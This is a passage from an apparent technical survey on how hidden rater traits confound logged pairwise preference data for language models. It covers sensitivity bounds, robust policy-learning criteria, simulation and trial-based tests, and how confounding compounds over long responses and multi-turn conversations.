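- α is the share of judgments that would be a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the interface allowed it.

Anonymous forced choices identify only μ. Even if raters without a preference choose by tossing a fair coin, the other two quantities can lie anywhere in the region

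0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a win rate of 0.60, μ is 0.2, so α could be anything from 0 to 0.8. If α is 0, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96. At one extreme, everyone chooses the technical answer with probability 0.6, and at the other, 60% of people always choose it and the rest never do.

Asking the same raters to judge the pair again identifies τ, because it equals the covariance between a rater's two labels:

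τ = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ².

Momentary variation cancels out of the covariance, so only the rater's stable tendencies contribute to it. Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier label. In the expert example, suppose each expert chooses the technical answer 90% of the time and each other rater chooses it 30% of the time. Two random raters then disagree 48% of the time, and a rater who judges the same pair twice gives different answers 30% of the time, so τ is 0.36.

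The identity holds only if the two labels are independent given the rater's stable preferences. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimate of τ will be too large.

Letting raters abstain identifies α directly, and combining abstention with repeated labels identifies all three quantities. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, where a developer had to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the model or ask for more information. Forced choices alone did little better than chance, and only the combination of repeated labels and abstention reliably led to the right decision. Neither repeated labels nor abstentions measure average utility, because a rater can hold a stable preference without caring much about it.

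### When the log is also confounded

Repeated labels can also help bound the error from confounding. A stable trait cannot explain more of the variation in verdicts than all stable differences between raters combined. In the confounded expert log, repeated labels from the raters who saw the pair would show that stable differences account for 34% of the variance in their choices. This figure is an upper limit for R_Y², the outcome parameter in the omitted-variable-bias model. With the same limit on how strongly expertise affects what raters see, the largest possible error in the win rate falls from 0.31 to 0.18. The limit on R_Y² does not cover temporary circumstances, such as a user's task that day.

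A developer estimating average utility from a confounded log has to allow for uncertainty about both the win rate and strength of preference. The table applies the choice model of Gölz and colleagues to the expert example, with β = ln 99. The last column gives every difference in average utility between the technical and plain answers consistent with the win rate.

| Evidence | Win rate | Difference in average utility |
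|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.60 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Confounded log, assuming no confounding | 0.78 | 0.26 to 0.66 |
| Confounded log, with Γ = 4 | 0.49 to 0.86 | −0.22 to 0.79 |

Even with random assignment, the technical answer might be slightly worse on average than the plain one. This would happen if 29% of people found the technical answer worthless and the plain answer perfect, while everyone else preferred the technical answer by 0.36. The range of possible average differences is still narrower than it would be if people always chose what they prefer, when it would run from −0.4 to 0.6. Under the noisy model, people who barely care choose almost at random, so they cannot produce a clear majority by themselves.

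Even when the win rate is known, the unknown strength of preference leaves a range 0.39 wide, and allowing for confounding with Γ = 4 widens it by another 0.61. If the expert and non-expert choice rates each reflect a single utility difference, the true difference in average utility is 0.15, which is outside the range that assumes no confounding.

### Claims that need only win rates

A developer needs only a win rate to claim that people would choose the new model's answers 60% of the time, or that most comparisons favour the new model. Random assignment is enough to support either claim for the population sampled. If the log is confounded, bounds on the win rate are enough when the whole interval supports the claim. Zhang and Ranganath's argument for making win rates the target of evaluation therefore applies without any assumption about strength of preference.

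A developer making such a claim must name the opponent, because a policy that beats one reference policy may not beat another. In the chain of four responses, each response beats the one before it, but the first beats the fourth. A developer can also claim that no permitted rival would win more than half its comparisons with the new policy. This claim still requires only win rates, but for every permitted rival.

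To claim that users are more satisfied on average, or that the benefits to most people outweigh the harm to a few, a developer needs evidence of how strong people's preferences are. A high win rate can replace that evidence only if the developer can justify a value of β. At β = ln 99, any win rate above 62% implies higher average utility, but if people always choose what they prefer, even when the preference is slight, no win rate below 100% implies it.

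## Learning a policy from bounds, and how the methods have been tested

Hidden confounding usually does more damage when a developer trains a new policy than when they evaluate an existing one. Training favours responses with high estimated win rates, including some whose estimates are high because of confounding in the log rather than because people like them.

Suppose ten answers to a prompt all have a true win rate of 0.5 against the same reference answer, and hidden confounding independently moves each estimate up or down by 0.1 with equal chance. A fixed policy that gives the ten answers equally often has an estimated value of 0.5 on average, which is correct. A learned policy that always gives the answer with the highest estimate will almost certainly have an estimated value of 0.6, because the chance that all ten errors are negative is about one in a thousand. Its true value is still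 0.5. Testing it on held-out labels from the same log won't reveal the error, because those labels have the same confounding.

RLHF can then magnify the error. In the expert example, confounding makes the fitted reward gap between the technical and plain answers too large by 0.86. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, this error multiplies the odds of the technical answer by e^(0.86/0.1), or about 5,400. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the plain answer about once in 314,000 responses, instead of the once in 59 that the correct reward gap would produce.

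This does little harm in the expert example, because most people do prefer the technical answer. It does more harm when confounding reverses the ranking. If experts chose the technical answer 75% of the time and others 15%, its true win rate would be 0.45, but its win rate in the log would be 0.63. With the same penalty, the trained model would give the technical answer 99.5% of the time, even though it is the less popular one. A model trained on representative labels would give it 12% of the time.

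### Choosing when each value is a range

Optimising bounds is safer than optimising a confounded estimate, but the developer can't maximise a range without first deciding which part of it matters. Three criteria for this choice are common. In each, a "world" is any set of true win rates that the bounds allow.

- **Worst-case value:** choose the policy with the largest min V(π), where the minimum is over worlds.
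- **Worst-case regret:** choose the policy with the smallest max [V(best policy in that world) − V(π)].
- **Guaranteed improvement:** choose the policy with the largest min [V(π) − V(baseline)], where the baseline is usually the policy already in use.

Suppose a product currently gives an illustrated answer to a prompt, and the developer could replace it with the plain or technical one. The table gives win rates against the plain answer. The technical answer's range comes from the expert example with Γ = 4, and the other numbers are invented. Assume that any combination of values within the ranges is possible.

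| Answer | Lowest win rate | Highest win rate | Largest regret | Guaranteed change from the current answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Technical | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Illustrated (current) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 |

Worst-case value selects the plain answer, worst-case regret selects the technical one, and guaranteed improvement selects the illustrated one, which is the current answer. Worst-case value ignores the possibility that the technical answer might win 86% of comparisons. Regret includes it, because a developer who rejected the technical answer might have missed a large gain. Uncertainty about the current answer lowers every rival's guaranteed improvement, since the current answer's value might be as high as 0.60. Keeping the current answer always gives an improvement of zero.

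The names in the literature are confusing. Kallus and Zhou call their criterion minimax regret, but they measure regret against a fixed baseline, so it is guaranteed improvement. Hess and colleagues describe worst-case value and guaranteed improvement as equivalent, but the table shows that they differ. Their upper bound on regret uses the baseline's worst value in one term and its best in the other, so it allows the illustrated answer to be 20 points worse than itself. The bound is still valid, but it cannot show that keeping the baseline is safe.

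*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of two options, where the difference is easiest to see. Maximising worst-case value means choosing a treatment when its lower bound exceeds the lower bound for no treatment. Guaranteeing an improvement over no treatment requires the treatment's lower bound to exceed the *upper* bound for no treatment. The paper shows that neither criterion needs randomisation when the policy is unrestricted. In both, the worst case is an average of bounds weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the policy can put all its weight on the option with the better bound.

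Regret is different because the best alternative changes from world to world. Always giving the technical answer risks a regret of 0.11 if the illustrated answer turns out to be better. Giving the technical answer 80% of the time and the illustrated answer 20% of the time lowers the largest regret to 0.09. A language model can easily follow such a policy because it already samples its responses.

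A common objection is that planning for the worst case makes developers too cautious. If the plain answer is the baseline and the technical answer is the only alternative, switching could lose about 1 point or gain 36. A developer who maximizes either worst-case value or guaranteed improvement would keep the plain answer. Jin and colleagues contrast these criteria with a rule from Pu and Zhang, who recommend an uncertain treatment if its possible gain is larger than its possible loss. Under that rule, the developer would choose the technical answer.

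Kallus and Zhou defend caution by arguing that a policy should not replace current care if it might leave patients worse off. The argument is strong when a new policy's mistakes are worse than the old policy's. It might apply to a chatbot's advice on drug doses, but it gives little reason to favor an existing style of answer over a new one when both are harmless. Regret seems the better criterion for that choice. Γ also limits how bad the worst case can be, so part of the disagreement about caution is about what value Γ should take.

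### Training against the worst weights

Kallus and Zhou developed an algorithm for guaranteed improvement. They write outcomes as losses, so the signs here are reversed to make higher values better. Their results are for treatments such as drugs and have to be carried over to response pairs.

1. Estimate the nominal propensity of the treatment in each record, and calculate the range of inverse weights that the marginal sensitivity model allows.
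2. For a candidate policy, calculate each record's contribution to the improvement. This is the candidate's probability of giving the recorded treatment, minus the baseline's probability, times the outcome.
3. Find the permitted weights that make the candidate look worst. Within each treatment, records with contributions below some cutoff get the largest permitted weight and the rest get the smallest. Sorting the records makes the cutoff quick to find.
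4. Hold these weights fixed, adjust the policy's parameters slightly to raise the weighted improvement, and return to step 2.

In the expert example with Γ = 4, the worst weights lower the technical answer's win rate to 0.47, so the algorithm keeps the plain answer. With more complicated policies, repeated small adjustments may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Kallus and Zhou therefore start from several random points and return to the baseline if no candidate has a positive worst-case improvement. They also give an exact formulation for decision trees, which takes more computation.

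Their safety guarantee has the form

true improvement ≥ estimated worst-case improvement − margin,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of records n grows, even though the confounding remains. If the policy class includes the baseline, the best estimated worst-case improvement cannot be negative. The learned policy is therefore no worse than the baseline, apart from the margin. The guarantee requires bounded outcomes, a limit on the complexity of the policy class, a Γ large enough for the real confounding, and true propensities that are all at least some positive number ν.

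The last condition is a serious obstacle for text because the margin is proportional to 1/ν. If the rarest pair had a propensity of 0.001 instead of 0.5, the developer would need 250,000 times as many labels for the same margin, other things being equal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest grouping responses by their features to address overlap. This would raise the propensities, but the developer would have to assume that raters treat responses within a group alike.

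The estimated worst case can also be too pessimistic because the algorithm, like the method Dorn and Guo improved on, allows some weights that contradict the log. Jin and colleagues therefore call the bound loose. The earlier example with two prompts shows that the same regret interval isn't sharp, although Hess and colleagues describe it as sharp.

Kallus and Zhou offer a less cautious version for cases where only a few people are heavily confounded. It also limits the average distance between the true and nominal weights, so the developer has to justify that limit as well as Γ.

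### Closed-form bounds and corrected estimates

Hess and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case value. They optimise their averaged bounds directly, which is an ordinary optimisation problem, so they do not need to search for the worst weights.

The formula for each treatment's bound contains quantities that the analyst must estimate, including the propensity, the outcome cutoff and the average outcomes on either side of it. If the estimates are simply inserted into the formula, their errors carry over into the bound. Hess and colleagues add a correction that estimates this error and removes most of it. The remaining error depends on products of the estimates' errors, so if two estimates are each off by about 10%, the bound is off by closer to 1%. They proved that the corrected estimator is efficient, meaning that in large samples no comparable estimator has a lower variance.

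They also proved that, with high probability, every policy's true value is at least its estimated lower bound minus a margin. The theorem doesn't support their conclusion that optimising the bound optimises the true value, because a policy with a smaller lower bound may have a higher true value. In the expert example with Γ = 4, maximising the lower bound selects the plain answer even with unlimited data, although 60% of people prefer the technical one.

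The margin can also be large. For outcomes between 0 and 1, with Γ = 4 and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula gives a margin of 5 percentage points only with about two million records, before allowing for the complexity of the policy class. Guarantees of this kind often overstate the error in practice, but a developer could not use this one to certify a policy trained on 10,000 labels.

Jin and colleagues use the same kind of correction for both worst-case value and guaranteed improvement with two treatments. They split the records into several parts and score each part with models fitted to the others, so no record influences the models that score it. Standard software for learning decision trees or other policies can then maximise the average score.

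The correction makes it practical to use flexible machine-learning models. Kallus and Zhou's guarantee requires errors in the estimated propensities to shrink like 1/√n, which is about 0.01 for 10,000 records. Jin and colleagues require them to shrink only slightly faster than 1/n^(1/4), which is about 0.1 for the same number of records. Under their assumptions, the learned policy's shortfall shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), where d measures the complexity of the policy class. This shortfall is measured against the best policy under the worst-case criterion, so it can vanish while the policy remains far from the one people would like best.

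Like Hess and colleagues' estimator, this one isn't meant for binary labels. A developer could still optimise averages of the binary bounds given earlier, but would need a different correction for errors in the estimated win rates and propensities.

### Tests with invented confounding

Researchers can calculate a learned policy's true value in a simulation, because the simulation generates everyone's outcome under every treatment. Kallus and Zhou generated 50 datasets of 200 people each, with confounding at Γ = 1.5. The robust algorithm learned better policies than two methods that assumed no confounding.

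Hess and colleagues varied the strength of the confounding and gave both robust methods the correct Γ. The table shows the gain over a policy that assigns treatment at random, averaged over ten runs for each value of Γ.

| True Γ | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust, assuming no confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
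| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The new method had the smallest gain at Γ = 2 and the largest from Γ = 4 upwards. Caution can therefore do more harm than good when confounding is mild. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Kallus and Zhou's method isn't entirely fair, because that method is designed to guarantee improvement over a baseline and to return to the baseline when nothing else is provably better.

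Hess and colleagues also tested wrong values of Γ. When the true Γ was 7, their method beat the standard doubly robust one even with Γ set to 100, while the performance of Kallus and Zhou's method dropped towards the baseline as Γ was set further above 7. Kallus and Zhou's method also did worse with more treatments, even with the correct Γ, which Hess and colleagues attribute to noisier propensity estimates. This problem could be worse for text, because a language model chooses among far more responses than there were treatments in any of these simulations.

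Jin and colleagues simulated 2,000 people with a true Γ of 4.48 and repeated the experiment 100 times. Their formulas imply that treatment helps about 59% of people, but the policy from a method that assumed no confounding treated 95%. As the assumed Γ rose, the share treated fell abruptly under Kallus and Zhou's method and gradually under the guaranteed-improvement version of the new method. The true value of that version's policy peaked at an assumed Γ of about 2.7. It did better than the worst-case-value version when the assumed Γ was below the true one, and worse when it was above. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the two criteria complement each other, though a crossover in one simulated population may not occur in others.

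In all three papers' simulations, the researchers chose a Γ and then made the hidden confounder push every person's odds of treatment to that limit. This shows whether an algorithm uses a correct Γ well, but not what Γ is in a real log or whether a single limit describes the confounding there. This setup also favours methods built for the worst case, since a real trait may have extreme effects on a few people and little effect on everyone else.

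Hess and colleagues came closer to real data with the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removing blood pressure from the records. The aim was to increase survival time. Their method found the best policy overall when Γ was set to 24.

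A Γ of 24 is surprisingly high, because the deletions would correspond to a Γ of only about 2 if the four groups were equal in size and half the patients had above-average pressure. So the best result doesn't show that the method works well when given the correct Γ. A developer also couldn't find the best setting this way, because finding it required the unconfounded trial data.

### Tests with real confounding

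Jin and colleagues applied their methods to two American programmes where people's choices affected who took part. The National Job Training Partnership Act study randomised eligibility for training among 9,223 applicants, but about 23% did not follow their assignment. To choose Γ, Jin and colleagues first calculated bounds using the random eligibility as an instrumental variable. They then raised Γ until their methods' lower bounds were no higher than the instrumental-variable ones for 80% of applicants. This gave a Γ of 2.5 for guaranteed improvement and 4.5 for worst-case value.

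The standard method, which assumed no confounding, recommended training for nearly everyone. As Γ rose, the robust method recommended it for fewer people, favouring those with more education but lower previous earnings. For Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families, the standard method recommended enrolling no children, while the robust one gave priority to children with lower family incomes and less educated mothers.

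The Head Start result shows that a robust policy does not always keep the status quo. Maximising the guaranteed improvement over non-enrolment could hardly have produced this result, because raising Γ can only lower the guaranteed benefit of enrolling. Maximising worst-case value could have produced it, if the worst case was worse without Head Start than with it. The robust method changed the recommendations in both programmes, but no separate trial tested whether it improved them.

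Park, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, report a similar pattern for the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment. A lottery gave some households the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme, but some winners did not enrol. The uncertainty comes from the hidden mix of people who enrol only if offered the chance and people who would enrol anyway, not from confounding of the lottery. Park and colleagues limit that uncertainty with an odds ratio similar to Γ and learn decision trees that maximise worst-case value. Among the policies they considered, allowing larger departures from the usual assumption of principal ignorability favoured offering access to everyone, provided access had no cost or capacity limit.

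Under their theory, the tree's worst-case value approaches the best achievable with enough data, but its decisions are guaranteed to settle only if one policy is clearly better than all others that make different decisions. If two trees make very different decisions but have nearly the same worst-case value, different samples from the same population could lead a developer to deploy different policies.

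The most informative test is Kallus and Zhou's use of the Women's Health Initiative, because they could check policies learned from real, confounded records against a randomized trial. They trained policies for hormone therapy on 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial, where a random half received treatment. In the observational study, women who chose hormone therapy may have exercised more or eaten better, which could make the treatment look healthier than it was. Doctors may also have prescribed it to women with worse symptoms, which could bias the records in the other direction.

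The outcome was partly artificial. Kallus and Zhou used systolic blood pressure instead of heart disease and gave treatment a fixed bonus for its other benefits, such as relief from menopausal symptoms. They repeated the analysis for 15 bonus sizes from 0.5 to 1.5. The table shows, for six of these, how much better each learned policy did in the trial than treating nobody.

| Bonus for treatment | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.15 | Γ = 1.20 | Γ = 1.28 | Γ = 7.4 |
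|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | −0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.79 | −0.86 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.93 | −0.24 | 0.21 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1.21 | −0.08 | −0.48 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

A Γ of 1.05 allows for almost no confounding, and at 11 of the 15 bonuses the resulting policy did worse than treating nobody. With a Γ of 1.15, this happened at only three. Two standard methods that ignored confounding also did harm at a bonus of 0.93. With a very large Γ, the algorithm treated nobody, which was safe but gave up benefits when the bonus was high.

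The results don't fully support the safety guarantee. At a bonus of 1.43, raising Γ from 1.15 to 1.28 turned a gain of 0.21 into a loss of 0.51. If the theorem's conditions held and the samples were large enough, a larger Γ should not have made the policy harmful. The confounding may have been stronger than Γ = 1.28 allows, or the algorithm may have stopped at a poor solution. The differences may also be sampling noise, which is hard to rule out because Kallus and Zhou list these figures without margins of error. The guarantee also covers only the population that supplied the records, and the women in the trial may have differed from those in the observational study.

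Kallus and Zhou also show how an analyst might have chosen Γ without the trial. They removed each recorded variable in turn and measured how much the estimated odds of treatment changed. Apart from a few strong predictors such as age, most changes were by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. They then trained policies with different values of Γ and calculated how badly each could do if the real confounding were stronger or weaker than assumed. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 remained safe when the real confounding was as high as 1.2 and lost little when it was lower. This value of Γ is close to the 1.15 column, where the policy matched or beat treating nobody for 12 of the 15 bonuses. The choice still depends on a judgment that no unrecorded trait mattered as much as age. If a preference log records only prompts, responses and votes, the developer has no rater traits for this comparison.

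## Long responses and multi-turn conversations

The women in the hormone study either took the treatment or did not, and both choices were common. A chatbot can answer one prompt in more ways than anyone could label, so any particular pair of responses has a propensity close to zero. The number of possible texts multiplies with every turn of a conversation.

### When every pair is rare

With no assumption about hidden traits, the true win rate lies between eμ and eμ + 1 − e. As e approaches zero, this range widens to the whole interval from 0 to 1, whatever the labels. Under the marginal sensitivity model, the weights that correct the labels then range from 1/Γ to Γ, and the bounds become

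lower bound = max{ μ/Γ, 1 − (1 − μ)Γ }

upper bound = min{ μΓ, 1 − (1 − μ)/Γ }.

These are the earlier bounds for raters who never saw the pair, a group that now includes nearly all raters. Because odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are tiny, Γ now also limits a ratio of probabilities. With Γ = 1.5, no hidden trait can make a pair more than 1.5 times as likely to appear, or less than two-thirds as likely. Statisticians use similar limits for continuous treatments such as doses, where any exact value has probability zero. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) keeps the ratio of true to nominal probability density between 1/γ and γ. *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions* (2022) also uses a density ratio, and notes that practitioners know odds ratios better.

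An observed majority could be a true tie once the lower bound falls to one half. Both expressions in the lower bound must then be at most one half, so Γ must be at least 2μ and at least 1/(2(1 − μ)). For μ above one half the second requirement is stricter, because 4μ(1 − μ) is less than 1. A tie is therefore possible from

Γ = 1 / (2(1 − μ)).

For an observed win rate of 0.78, this is 2.27, compared with 3.55 when the pair appears in half of all sessions. For a win rate of 0.60, it is 1.25, compared with 1.5. A true tie would look like a 60% win rate if people who would reject the first response saw the pair just a fifth less often than average.

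| Observed win rate | Γ | Range if the pair appears in half of sessions | Range if the pair almost never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1.5 | 0.725 to 0.817 | 0.670 to 0.853 |
| 0.78 | 4 | 0.488 to 0.863 | 0.195 to 0.945 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.400 to 0.733 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.375 to 0.750 | 0.150 to 0.900 |

Considering all the pairs together doesn't help much either when there are many possible answers. In the earlier example with three technical answers and Γ = 4, requiring each rater's propensities to add up to 1 raised the lowest possible policy value from 0.39 to 0.503. With ten equally common technical answers, the same requirement raises it only from 0.25 to 0.28, and with very many answers, the lowest value approaches 0.195 with or without the requirement.

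Long responses also make a small Γ harder to defend. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a remembered fact about the user makes each token of a 300-token answer 1% more likely, that exact answer becomes about 20 times as likely. Most of this increase may reflect wording that no rater cares about, but a limit on the probability of exact texts has to allow for it. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen let the limit vary with the two treatments compared. A developer could therefore assume little confounding between near-identical answers and more between answers that differ in style.

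### What logged sampling probabilities settle

A developer who runs the model can record the probability of each response when the model generates it. If the sampler's only input was the logged prompt, this probability is both the nominal and the true propensity. Γ is then 1 by design, so the developer does not have to guess how strong a hidden trait might be.

Recording probabilities helps even when the sampler used information that the log omits, such as a memory profile. The recorded probability is the true propensity, so the developer can use it to weight labels without keeping the profile. In the expert example, a log that records 0.8 for each expert's label and 0.2 for everyone else's would give the correct win rate of 0.60 without a column for expertise.

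The recorded probability must cover everything that determined which pair appeared, including the choice of model and any filter that discarded responses. If a router always sends subscribers to one model, answers that only another model would write have zero probability for subscribers, and no weight can correct for that. Sampling probabilities also do not correct for users choosing whether to vote. Rawat (2026) likewise explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the probability of an action given the recorded history serves as a propensity, but a causal interpretation needs further assumptions about how actions relate to outcomes.

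Bhargava and Jain (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, estimate how well a new policy would agree with human feedback without running another human study. They use lists of responses that a logging policy generated and people ranked. Such estimates can be very noisy for long texts because the weight on a response is a product of one probability ratio per token. If these ratios vary independently around 1 with a variance of 0.01, the mean square of the weight for a 500-token response is 1.01^500, or about 145. By the usual rule for effective sample size, 10,000 labels are then equivalent to about 69 unweighted ones.

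### Responses unlike any in the log

The bounds require an observed win rate for every pair the new policy may produce, but almost none of these pairs has a label, so in practice μ is a reward model's prediction from other texts. Γ limits the error from hidden traits, not the error in that prediction. The win rate of a response that the logging policy could never have given could be anything from 0 to 1, even with Γ = 1.

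Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same obstacle when learning from fixed data. A coefficient measures how well the data cover the situations the new policy reaches, and if the coefficient is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier advises developers with poor coverage to report intervals and delay deployment until they can collect more data.

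Partial coverage can cause large losses even without confounding, because training moves the policy away from the responses people judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a remedy on a summarisation task. Periodically retraining the reward model, with more weight on labelled responses that the current policy would give, raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%. The verdicts came from another reward model instead of people, so hidden rater traits did not affect the results.

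Grouping texts by their features can restore overlap. For this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that the features capture everything about the texts that affects raters' rewards, and that every combination of features have a positive chance of appearing. The expert example fits if "the pair" means any technical answer against any plain one. Such a pair could appear in half of all sessions even if no exact wording appeared twice. Grouping also removes irrelevant differences in wording from Γ.

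If the features leave out something raters care about, the estimate is biased even with random assignment. Suppose a developer groups answers only by length, and raters care about correctness. In the log, 80% of the long answers are correct, but only half of the new policy's long answers are. If a correct long answer beats the short reference answer 80% of the time and an incorrect one beats it 30% of the time, long answers win 70% of logged comparisons, but the new policy's long answers would win only 55%. Because the raters' traits didn't affect which answers they saw, Γ is 1 and the bounds shrink to a single incorrect value.

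Adding features makes the first condition more plausible and the second harder to meet. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are rarely concise and that professional topics rarely get an informal tone, so some combinations hardly ever appear. In their test on UltraFeedback, a public set of scored responses, such correlations made reward models less accurate on new combinations. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses similarity between generated sentences to learn from logged feedback. This avoids fixed groups, but the similarity measure still has to reflect what users respond to.

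### How confounding compounds over turns

Suppose users give one verdict at the end of a conversation, as they do on compar:IA, and a developer wants to know what they would have decided if a new policy had written every reply. The weight for a conversation of T turns multiplies the weights for its turns:

W = [e₁ / e₁(u)] × [e₂ / e₂(u)] × … × [e_T / e_T(u)].

Each e is the propensity of a reply given the recorded conversation so far. If each factor can lie anywhere from 1/Γ to Γ, the product over T turns can lie anywhere from 1/Γ^T to Γ^T. With Γ = 1.5, the product over five turns can be as large as 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Over five turns, an observed win rate of 0.78 could be a true tie if Γ is only 1.18 per turn, and a win rate of 0.60 could be a tie if Γ is 1.05.

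The total limit of 7.6 by itself would put a win rate observed at 0.78 between 0.10 and 0.97. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* also requires the weights to be consistent with the data at every step, which raises the lower bound to 0.15 in this example. The paper gives each period its own limit, which suits a developer who knows where confounding can occur. If a hidden profile affects only the first reply, with Γ = 4, and later replies are sampled using only recorded text, the total limit is 4 instead of 4⁵, or 1,024. The paper's results cover treatment sequences fixed in advance, but a chatbot chooses each reply based on what the user has just written.

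Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example in which confounding causes a large error even though the actions have no effect. In a chatbot version of the example, half the users approve of every conversation and half approve of none. The old policy gives technical replies 60% of the time to the first group and 40% of the time to the second. The true approval rate of an always-technical policy is 50%. But among logged conversations with only technical replies, approval is 60% after one turn, 88% after five and 98% after ten, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

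This compounding matters for claims about whole conversations. A claim about the next reply involves the Γ of a single turn when raters compare two replies at that turn and the log keeps the earlier dialogue, as in Llama 3.

### Limiting the confounding to one decision

Because of this compounding, Namkoong and colleagues assume that a hidden confounder affects only one decision, at a known time. Their motivating example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When a patient arrives, doctors may use unrecorded facts to decide whether to give antibiotics, then follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs.

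A naive bound multiplies each outcome by Γ or 1/Γ, whichever makes the new policy look worse. Namkoong and colleagues get a tighter bound by also requiring the ratios between the two groups' outcome distributions to average 1. They compute this bound with a regression that penalises errors more heavily in one direction, so the method works with continuous patient data.

In a test of the method on simulated patients, the advantage of early antibiotics held up to a Γ of 5.6, compared with 1.75 under the naive bound. A second simulation concerned children with autism who speak very little. One policy started with language therapy and added a speech device for slow responders, and the other used the device throughout. With no confounding in the data, the advantage of the adaptive policy held up to a Γ of 2.78, compared with 1.32 under the naive bound. In a version with confounded data, it held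 up to 4.2.

These are Rosenbaum ratios with square roots of 2.37, 1.67 and 2.05, so the three conclusions are guaranteed to hold only for marginal limits up to those values. Namkoong and colleagues also found that beyond about ten steps, too few records resembled the new policy's decisions to give reliable estimates.

Assuming a single confounded decision is reasonable when a service assigns each user one language model for the whole conversation. A developer comparing those same language models can treat the assignment as the only action, so confounding enters once, however long the conversation lasts. The assumption fits poorly when the service uses memory, because a user's profile can influence every reply. It also doesn't let the developer use the assignment to evaluate a new policy whose replies none of those language models would write.

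### Traits that last the whole conversation

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) avoid multiplying weights by studying a process that runs forever. They compare how often the old and new policies visit each recorded state, and derive sharp bounds on the new policy's long-run average reward under the marginal sensitivity model. Their main assumption, which they call memoryless confounding, is that the ratio of these visit rates is the same for every value of the hidden variable.

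They say this covers both a fixed trait of each individual and a circumstance redrawn at every step. The expert example shows that a fixed trait can violate it. Suppose the recorded state is the style of the last reply, and the new policy is technical 90% of the time with everyone. Experts used to get technical replies 80% of the time, so their ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Other users got them 20% of the time, so their ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The condition that Kallus and Zhou prove sufficient doesn't cover a fixed trait either.

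Other assumptions fit chat poorly. The bounds require the reward to depend only on the recorded state, but a rater's verdict also depends on the rater. They also require the process to keep returning to the same states, but conversations end and a full transcript rarely recurs. Kallus and Zhou tested their bounds on a two-state random walk and a three-by-three grid, both far simpler than text.

In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) takes the memoryless assumption to mean that the confounder is drawn afresh at each step, and shows how much the bounds can depend on this assumption. In a 20-step simulation with confounding only at the first step, the new policy's estimated value was −15.7 and the old policy's value was −18.2. Bruns-Smith's lower bound, which assumes fresh draws, was −16.0, so the new policy still looked better. The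 method of Namkoong and colleagues, which allows a lasting confounder, gave a lower bound of −64.5. The two methods use different sensitivity models, but the second bound was still unusable when Bruns-Smith used the same Γ for both.

Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, study what they call a global confounder, which stays fixed throughout a sequence of decisions and so is the closest match to a rater trait. They show that a hidden variable with memory can make fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, give wrong estimates even when Γ is 1. The method estimates the remaining reward from the current recorded state, but if a trait persists, earlier steps contain further information about it. Weighting whole sequences by their true propensities avoids this error, as Bruns-Smith notes, so a developer with logged probabilities should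 use the full transcript instead of a short summary.

A persistent trait can also help, because repeated behaviour reveals it. Kausik and colleagues group sequences with similar behaviour, estimate the new policy's value within each group and average the results, weighted by group size. With enough data, this recovers the true value instead of a range. In a sepsis simulation where they hid whether each patient had diabetes, the method did much better than methods that ignored the confounder.

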